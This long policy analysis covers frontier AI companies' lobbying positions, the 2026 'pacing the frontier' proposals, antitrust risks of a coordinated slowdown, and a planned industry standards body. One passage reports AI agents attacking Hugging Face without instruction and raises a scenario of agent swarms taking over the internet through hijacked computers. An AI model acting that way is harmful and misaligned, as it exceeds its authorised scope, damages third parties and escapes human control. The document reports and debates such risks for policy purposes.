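If a coalition of all six companies could take a position only when every member had publicly taken it in its own name, it could take no position on any of the six items in the table. The EU code comes closest, since five members signed it and Meta refused. Without Meta, the other five would share one position, on the EU code. Removing any other single member would still leave no joint position, because Meta's refusal would remain and Amazon and Microsoft have no known position on the other items.

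Real coalitions are less demanding, because a member that doesn't care about a bill will often let the others go ahead. A looser rule treats silence as consent and requires only that no two members be on opposite sides. All six could then have supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic would still have disagreed with other members on SB 1047 and preemption, as would Meta on the EU code.

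| Group | Same public side | No public clash |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 3 |
| All except Meta | 1 | 4 |
| All except Anthropic | 0 | 5 |
| All except Meta and Anthropic | 1 | 6 |
| Google and OpenAI | 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 4 | 4 |

Under the strict rule, Anthropic and OpenAI share four positions, more than any other pair, on the EU code and the three state laws. This is surprising, because their chief executives criticize each other in public, and it partly depends on timing. OpenAI came around to SB 53 late, and both companies welcomed the RAISE Act only after the governor had signed it. A lobbying body needs its members to agree while legislators can still change the text. If we count only the positions that both companies took in time, Anthropic and OpenAI share two. Google and OpenAI move ahead with three, since both opposed SB 1047 and supported the EU code and preemption.

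The looser rule probably overstates how much the six agree. Google's silence on SB 315 may mean that it had no objection or that it was content to let a trade group object, and anyone trying to form a coalition would have to ask Google which.

These counts are also limited because six measures are a small sample, and the three state laws are nearly the same measure. If those laws count as a single question, Anthropic and OpenAI agree on two questions out of four. The counts also record positions the companies reached separately, while part of a coalition's purpose is to make members bargain before they announce anything. The Illinois talks suggest that two rivals can change their positions substantially within a month when a legislature is about to act.

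Private positions may also differ from public ones. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. If that is right, Amazon and Microsoft were lobbying for preemption while saying nothing about it in public, and their empty cells in that row are misleading.

Anthropic had a more embarrassing version of the same problem in October 2026, when someone leaked a federal AI safety bill it had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the text.

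Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company which circulates a bill shows what it will settle for. A coalition's members would face the same difficulty of guessing whether the others would accept less in private meetings with senators than they demanded in public.

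### Why they disagree

Some of the splits follow from how the companies make money. Meta built its early AI strategy on open weights, publishing the trained numbers that make up a model so that anyone could download and run it. A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model or repair its safeguards, but nobody can do either once thousands of people have copies. A duty to be able to shut down a model, or liability for what others do with a modified copy, is therefore much harder on an open developer than on a closed one. This was one of Meta's main complaints about SB 1047.

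Meta refused to sign the EU code on broader grounds. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went well beyond the AI Act. The other five members presumably had doubts about the code too, but decided that signing it was the easier way to deal with the regulator.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computing power to other AI companies. SB 1047 would have made cloud providers collect information about customers who bought enough computing to train a very large model, so for these three it was a rule about customers as well as about their own research. The cloud business may also explain some of the silence. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. When Anthropic and OpenAI backed rival bills in Illinois, Amazon and Microsoft each had a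 reason to stay out of it. (Neither has given this reason in public.)

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and run services with billions of users. Many state AI laws cover subjects unrelated to catastrophes, such as children's use of chatbots, faked images and automated decisions. A company with large consumer products has to comply with most of them. A broad federal override of state AI laws would therefore benefit Google and Meta considerably, even if no state ever regulated frontier models again. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, would gain less.

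Audits and safety reports cost roughly the same whatever a company earns, so they burden the biggest companies least, but penalties that scale with turnover expose those companies to the largest fines. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Amazon's sales were about $638 billion in 2024, most of them from retail and cloud computing, so its maximum fine would have been about $19 billion. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million for the same breach. Because a conglomerate's maximum fine depends on revenue from all its businesses, its lawyers will read a draft rule with that larger penalty in mind.

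Members' beliefs about risk also matter, though they are hard to separate from their interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had felt possible. He now considered those measures insufficient, and cited the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws as evidence of the danger. Someone who thinks this will accept rules that slow his own company down, while someone who expects the danger to come gradually will want to see harm before accepting such rules.

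The Forum's entry conditions narrow this difference by requiring every member to acknowledge publicly that frontier models carry serious risks. Members can still disagree about how much a government should do about those risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also support the same law for nearly opposite reasons. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls his company's approach "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI lobbies for similar laws in enough states to create something close to a national standard, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. It still wants an actual national standard. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state laws, and the federal framework the company published in June 2026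 again put preemption first.

Anthropic treats state laws as a minimum on which other governments should build. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounts that Amodei opposed the ten-year freeze in 2025 because AI was moving much faster than that. A coalition of these two could have lobbied for SB 315 in Springfield without trouble, but it would have broken down in Washington as soon as a congressman offered to copy the bill into federal law on condition that no state could go beyond it.

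### Money on opposite sides

People at these companies have also been funding opposing sides in US elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It campaigns for a single national framework and against what its backers consider excessive state regulation. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, and its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

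In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, lead the group. Meta has its own political committees, which back state candidates friendly to the industry. The New York Times reported in February that Meta was putting $65 million into the committees.

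These figures are minimums because they date from before most of the 2026 campaign. At that point, Leading the Future had raised about six times what Anthropic had given to the opposing group, Public First Action, though that group was also seeking money elsewhere.

Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, so OpenAI can praise New York's law while its president funds a campaign against the man who wrote it. This would be a problem for a joint lobbying body, because a legislator who had just survived a campaign funded by one member's president, or who owed a seat to another member's money, would have some reason to doubt that the coalition spoke for both members.

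### Did the members converge in 2026?

This picture is arguably out of date. Between June and mid-July 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each published a detailed plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called their diagnoses the same and their prescriptions "remarkably similar". Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's plan, and Axios had heard that Mark Zuckerberg was writing a memo for Meta.

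All three plans included independent testing and a standards body led by the United States. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they differed over the role of the federal government. This is a large difference, since most of a bill specifies which powers each agency has and over whom. In September the leading developers also signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

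Amodei's next essay is a better test, because it came closer to an actual bill. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out an "early outline" of federal legislation with five elements:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would have to assess the dangers of their models.
- **Testing and auditing:** people outside the company would check the models and the company's safety work.
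- **Embedded evaluators:** independent examiners would work inside each developer with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit:** developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, so that AI systems could not improve themselves in a fast loop with little human control.
- **Pacing the frontier:** government would help set how fast the most capable models advance.

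VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days and add that Amodei suggested letting the government block training runs or releases. Amodei also took a side on the two questions that had divided the companies in Illinois and Washington. He wrote that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes these passages and mostly applauds them.

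Anthropic had already taken some of these steps on its own. It had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

OpenAI answered the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed. It proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This is as drastic as anything in Amodei's essay, and the two proposals could be combined. But Altman and Brockman proposed standards for developers to share, while Amodei wanted Congress to impose rules because, as he put it, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

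Google's and Microsoft's leaders were friendly but less specific. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments to "get this balance right." Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation." Neither statement commits a company to a 60-day wait. VandeHei and Allen's survey includes no response from Meta or Amazon.

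In the table's categories, one member would count as supporting Amodei's outline, one as having its own proposal, two as favouring regulation in general and two as having no known position. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". This seems a little harsh, since the essay was a day old and none of the other five members had attacked it. The sharpest objection came from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large developers could absorb its fixed costs but companies with many small custom models could not.

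The members' positions did move closer in 2026. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed a state bill centred on safety plans, and two years later OpenAI was endorsing compulsory audits. But the bills had also changed, with most of the liability that the companies had objected to dropped. The leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now all support outside testing of frontier models. A coalition could probably lobby for that today, so long as the bill didn't address preemption or liability, but Obernolte and Trahan's bill already includes preemption.

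## The 2026 slowdown proposal and the antitrust dispute

In September 2026, the leaders of four frontier developers publicly took the same side on whether to slow AI development, a much larger question than preemption. They did so within a day and without a coalition. Six days later, some of their customers sued, arguing that this public show of agreement was an illegal restraint on competition.

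### Nine hours on 12 September

Anthropic had raised the idea before. Its in-house institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that Anthropic's own lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal. (Nicholas Felstead is an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk.)

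On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

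"Pacing" in the essay does not mean stopping. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each developer takes in outside examiners, as in Amodei's later outline, to check its safety work and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination:** developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress.
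3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. But shared speed limits require competitors to agree, and Amodei conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least allow them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

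The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the times of the replies. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) posted "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

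Only Altman made a promise in his reply. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea without saying what their companies would do.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". He and Amodei were talking about different parts of the plan. A company doesn't need a waiver to let inspectors into its own offices, because it can do that without its rivals. A joint limit on the speed of progress requires an agreement between rivals, and Altman's statement doesn't show that OpenAI's lawyers would have let him sign one.

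Three of the four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum played no visible part. The companies' leaders instead answered one another on social media.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers.

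They claim that a slowdown harms subscribers by making their subscriptions worth less. Subscribers pay partly for the improvements that competition will bring, and they will get fewer of them if the leading companies all slow down. If a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month, each subscriber would lose $12 a year, which is too little to sue over alone. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $360 million.

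Proving an agreement is harder. The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published a proposal and three rivals publicly accepted it. An antitrust conspiracy doesn't require a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and the distributors adopted the terms it wanted. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy despite having no direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with each other.

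However, the film distributors had changed their contracts, whereas the AI companies had mostly just talked. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before anyone had much time to slow development. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) is another obstacle for the plaintiffs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites it for the rule that companies in a concentrated industry do not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by watching and following one another. The defendants can argue that Musk and Hassabis expressed an opinion, and that Altman announced a policy for his own company.

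The lawsuit was a day old when Huamani reported it on 19 September. The nationwide class was only proposed, and the companies had not commented. Anthropic's later six-week training delay could give the plaintiffs something more concrete to cite, although Anthropic presented the delay as its own choice.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. This concession fits the law, since petitioning immunity protects such requests. It also fits the position of their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who objects to the companies setting the pace themselves and argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

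### Why officials and critics distrusted the request

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which he said could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticizes large technology companies, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let companies this powerful collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

On 15 September, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether the companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their profits from new rivals. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*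 adds that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators.

If the four leaders slowed down alone, the companies behind them would catch up. The worry that a slowdown would protect the leaders from competition makes more sense when it comes with regulation. Rules that bind everyone would stop smaller companies from using the pause to close the gap, and the leaders would keep their customers while spending less on the race. Ferguson objected to the requests for a slowdown and regulation together.

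Critics also questioned the motives behind the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead has more to gain from a slower race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse". David Sacks, who later also attacked Amodei's November outline, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

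The companies had some answers. Amodei asked for permission to hold certain conversations, which is much narrower than permission to divide up a market. Anthropic had also accepted evaluators without asking for anything in return, and Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own share sale because it had too much safety work to do. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also set a limit on the slowdown because he thought American companies could not safely give up more than their lead over Chinese developers.

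These replies are better evidence that the companies are sincere than that an exemption would be safe from abuse. An honest company can still benefit from an exemption, and its successors may be less honest. The risk also depends heavily on the exemption's scope. Amodei described his waiver as narrow, while Law360 described the companies' request as a "broad" exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for comparing test results would be fairly easy to police, but one that let four companies agree on how fast they all release products would remove most of the competition that antitrust law exists to protect.

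### Why an agreed delay risks the per se rule

Courts treat agreements among competitors to limit output much like price-fixing, because scarcity raises prices. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. A joint pause in developing and releasing AI models looks like such an agreement. If a court saw it that way, the companies would lose without getting to explain why they had paused.

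In the same case, the Court judged the football limits under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreement among the teams. The NCAA, the college sports association that had imposed the limits, still lost. Felstead notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience of a type of arrangement. Frontier developers could make that argument about an AI pause, but they would be relying on a judge to accept it.

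Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work when a model fails. Developers of similar models stop too, and everyone resumes once they meet set safety thresholds. The scheme comes in four versions, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk varies widely among them:

- **Voluntary pausing:** each developer decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure. Section 1 requires an agreement, so the risk is low.
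- **A pausing agreement:** developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures and to stop certain work until it is safe to resume. A court could well treat this as an illegal limit on output.
- **A mutual auditor:** each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure, even at another company. An independent auditor with objective tests gives the companies a respectable case for the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still halt its rivals' work.
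- **A legal requirement:** a statute or regulation tells developers when to stop. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Amodei's proposals cover almost this whole range. Inviting evaluators in, when a company does it on its own, is close to voluntary pausing. Shared limits on speed would be a pausing agreement unless the government set them, as Amodei's November outline for legislation proposes. Embedded evaluators could come to resemble the mutual auditor if the same organisation worked inside several companies and its findings at one affected the others.

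The measures that make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous. Developers will not stop unless they trust their rivals to stop, so they want written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. In court, all of these would help prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but developers probably wouldn't keep to it.

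OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company's own decision to stop competing can become an agreement with a rival. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. Assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement that limits output.

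### Safety as a defence

The obvious defence of a slowdown is that racing could get people killed. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job, and the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

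Under the rule of reason, a defendant may show that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is dangerous. The engineers' argument had some merit, since a badly designed bridge can kill people. But the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a private society could not overrule it. Frontier developers who say that competition is too dangerous in their industry would be making almost the same argument.

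Developers could try to restate the safety argument in terms of competition. Customers cannot tell how safe a model is by using it, so a developer that spends heavily on safety may lose sales to one that doesn't. A shared standard could fix this by letting customers compare the safety of models. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* similarly argues that a rule against building unsafe AI might qualify for the rule of reason if it came from a professional body like those of doctors and lawyers, did not directly affect prices or output, and corrected a market failure such as customers' ignorance.

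The paper claims only that this argument is plausible, not that it would win. The argument also suits a ban on unsafe practices better than a slowdown, whose purpose is to affect how much AI companies produce and when. A professional body would consist of individual engineers, so a group of six companies might struggle to present itself as one.

Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and much of it would fall on people who never bought anything from them. A company's chief lawyer still has to decide whether finding out is worth the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

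### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the most useful existing statute. Congress passed its first version in 1984, after supporters argued that the fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The Act now covers joint research, testing, prototype development and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge contracts for this work under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

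Two developers could therefore be reasonably confident in signing a contract to design tests for dangerous abilities and share the technical results. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict how a partner markets or supplies its products, or exchanges of information on costs, sales or prices that the research doesn't reasonably require. It would probably not cover an agreement not to sell a model that the joint tests found dangerous.

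The Act gives similar protection to organisations that develop standards. By the Act's definition, this protection does not cover the companies that take part, which remain exposed if they use a standard to shut out a rival.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects and created "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes.

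The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Felstead doubts that the zones would have helped frontier developers much, because their market shares are so large. The withdrawal mainly deprived them of a public account of how enforcers would assess a joint safety project. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his doubts in September 2026 did not come from a general opposition to guidance on collaboration.

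By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November, which suggests the agencies had not yet settled the matter.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on it instead of waiting for guidelines. The department normally says that it does not currently intend to sue, declines to state its intentions, or says that it will sue if the plan goes ahead. Even the most favourable answer leaves the department free to change its mind and does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Felstead suspects that frontier developers have not asked because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

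Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers another, little-discussed route. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defence, and companies that carry out such an agreement may have a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this only as a subject for future work. This route would need a president who wanted the companies to coordinate, and Trump had just rejected their calls.

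None of these American measures would resolve the antitrust question in Europe, where a developer with a US waiver could still face an investigation in Brussels over the same agreement. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual antitrust exemptions in 2004. Since then, it has written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors, which covers sustainability.

### Proposals for reform

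Felstead would start with narrow changes to existing laws. Congress could amend the research Act to allow limits on output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability to carry out cyberattacks. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. The amendment would protect a joint pause after a failed test, but not a general agreement to slow down.

His model for sharing threat data is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would do the same for information and assistance aimed at reducing the risks of frontier models. The bill would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, which is a sensible precaution because "frontier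 model risk" could cover many conversations.

Felstead also wants new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for safety research, or a policy statement like the one the agencies issued on cybersecurity in 2014. Agencies can act faster than Congress, but they cannot stop private lawsuits, so neither new guidelines nor a favourable business review letter would have prevented the four subscribers from suing.

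Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, though he considers this the least likely option in the near term. Unlike an exemption, it would also let elected officials decide when a slowdown is justified, which should appeal to his critics. He rejects a general antitrust exemption for AI companies.

Many antitrust specialists are wary of even a limited exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them whether competing AI firms that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most resisted a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, and several favoured business review letters. The Chamber chose the panel, so this is not a survey of the profession, but the panel included experts from across the political spectrum.

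Their reasons differed. One thought that the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that Congress would write a good exemption. A third preferred that the government regulate frontier models directly, because developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

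In the most probing reply, a respondent disputed that existing law can already permit a genuine safety agreement. To approve one, an agency or court might have to weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety, which the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. If safety can justify less competition, so might any other social goal currently in favour. The respondent still preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can revise guidance more easily. But guidance cannot overrule the Supreme Court, so it would help most with testing and information-sharing and least with an agreed delay.

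### Four joint acts compared

The law treats the things frontier developers might do together very differently. The table starts with the safest.

| Joint act | Likely treatment | Main protection | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress | Immune | Petitioning immunity | Discussing release plans while drafting it |
| Shared threat data | Usually the rule of reason | Cyber-threat exemption, where it applies | Details of customers, prices or unreleased products |
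| Common testing standard | Usually the rule of reason | Research Act, for joint testing work | Agreeing not to sell models that fail |
| Agreed delay | Possibly illegal per se | No clear protection without a legal mandate | Binding commitments, inspections and penalties |

Shared threat data ranks above a testing standard because a warning, like those exchanged under the Forum's agreement, can leave each company free to decide how to respond. A common standard affects the market more, especially if customers or insurers start to require it, and smaller companies may not be able to afford the tests.

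A shared testing standard can also come to include an agreement to delay releases. Suppose six companies publish a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Each runs the test and decides for itself what to do with the result. Later, without changing the test, the companies agree that none of them will release a model that scores above a certain level until all six are satisfied with its safeguards.

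### Does antitrust law explain the missing voice?

Antitrust law is a good explanation for the lack of a formal agreement to slow down, but a poor one for the lack of a joint policy voice. Even the plaintiffs in California, who have a strong incentive to read the Sherman Act broadly, do not object to joint requests for regulation. The companies were also willing to approach Congress and regulators about an exemption, which is lobbying on their most sensitive antitrust subject.

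Developers' behavior in September suggests that fear of antitrust law was not the main obstacle. Four leaders publicly endorsed a plan that included coordinated limits on progress, but there is no sign that they followed it with a joint letter or a draft bill. If antitrust had been their main concern, they would have asked Congress for those limits in a joint letter, which would have been legally safer than their posts to one another.

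Antitrust fears probably have some marginal effect. To lobby for the compulsory wait in Amodei's November outline, a coalition has to choose a number of days. Whether a company prefers 60 days or 90 may depend on its unreleased models, which it should not discuss with its rivals. Associations can handle this by having staff collect each member's views separately and keeping a lawyer in the room, among other precautions. These cost money and take time, but broad associations of competitors use them routinely.

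An investigation can also hurt companies that have done nothing illegal, as happened to four carmakers after they made an emissions agreement with California. The subscribers' lawsuit could have a similar effect. If the court lets it proceed based on a few public posts, lawyers may tell chief executives to stop praising one another's proposals, which would discourage informal agreement more than formal lobbying.

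OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed at the end of the year over an issue that had little to do with antitrust law. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability limits, which would need a common measure of ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

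To calculate perplexity, researchers record the probability that a model gave to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that came next. For *N* words with probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, the perplexity is (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*). If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity on an agreed set of texts, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards before going below it.

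Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking, for instance, without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

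The two companies could lawfully argue this in public, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to publish its figures. A private agreement to stay within a limit would be much riskier because it would restrict what each company could sell. Under petitioning immunity, they could instead jointly ask Congress to impose the limit, but they would first have to agree on what to measure.

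## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be a second narrow coalition of frontier developers, alongside the Forum. SAFA could have far more influence than the Forum over how developers behave, but nothing reported so far suggests that it would lobby.

### What the companies have confirmed

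The plan began with an essay that Demis Hassabis published on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), leading developers would fund the proposed body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them, working with government laboratories on national security.

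At first, developers would voluntarily submit models about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, testing could become compulsory for any model distributed in the US. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year and said the other leading developers broadly agreed.

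On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The same report gives SAFA as the body's tentative name.

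A Chinese business journalist gives a fuller summary of The Information's reporting. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- **Testing:** supporting outside tests of models before developers deploy them.
- **Incident reports:** setting rules for how developers report safety and security failures.
- **Existing promises:** spelling out what developers must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made.
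- **Auditors:** certifying the organisations and people who check developers' work.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The membership rules were also undecided, and Stan notes that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

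The group had discussed filling the top posts with Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. It had not approached everyone on its list. The companies appear to want a body that could survive a change of government, since these candidates served in both Republican and Democratic administrations.

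The companies had first wanted federal oversight. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private body. 李 reports that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. If those sources are right, the companies are going ahead without a regulator partly because the government asked them to act first.

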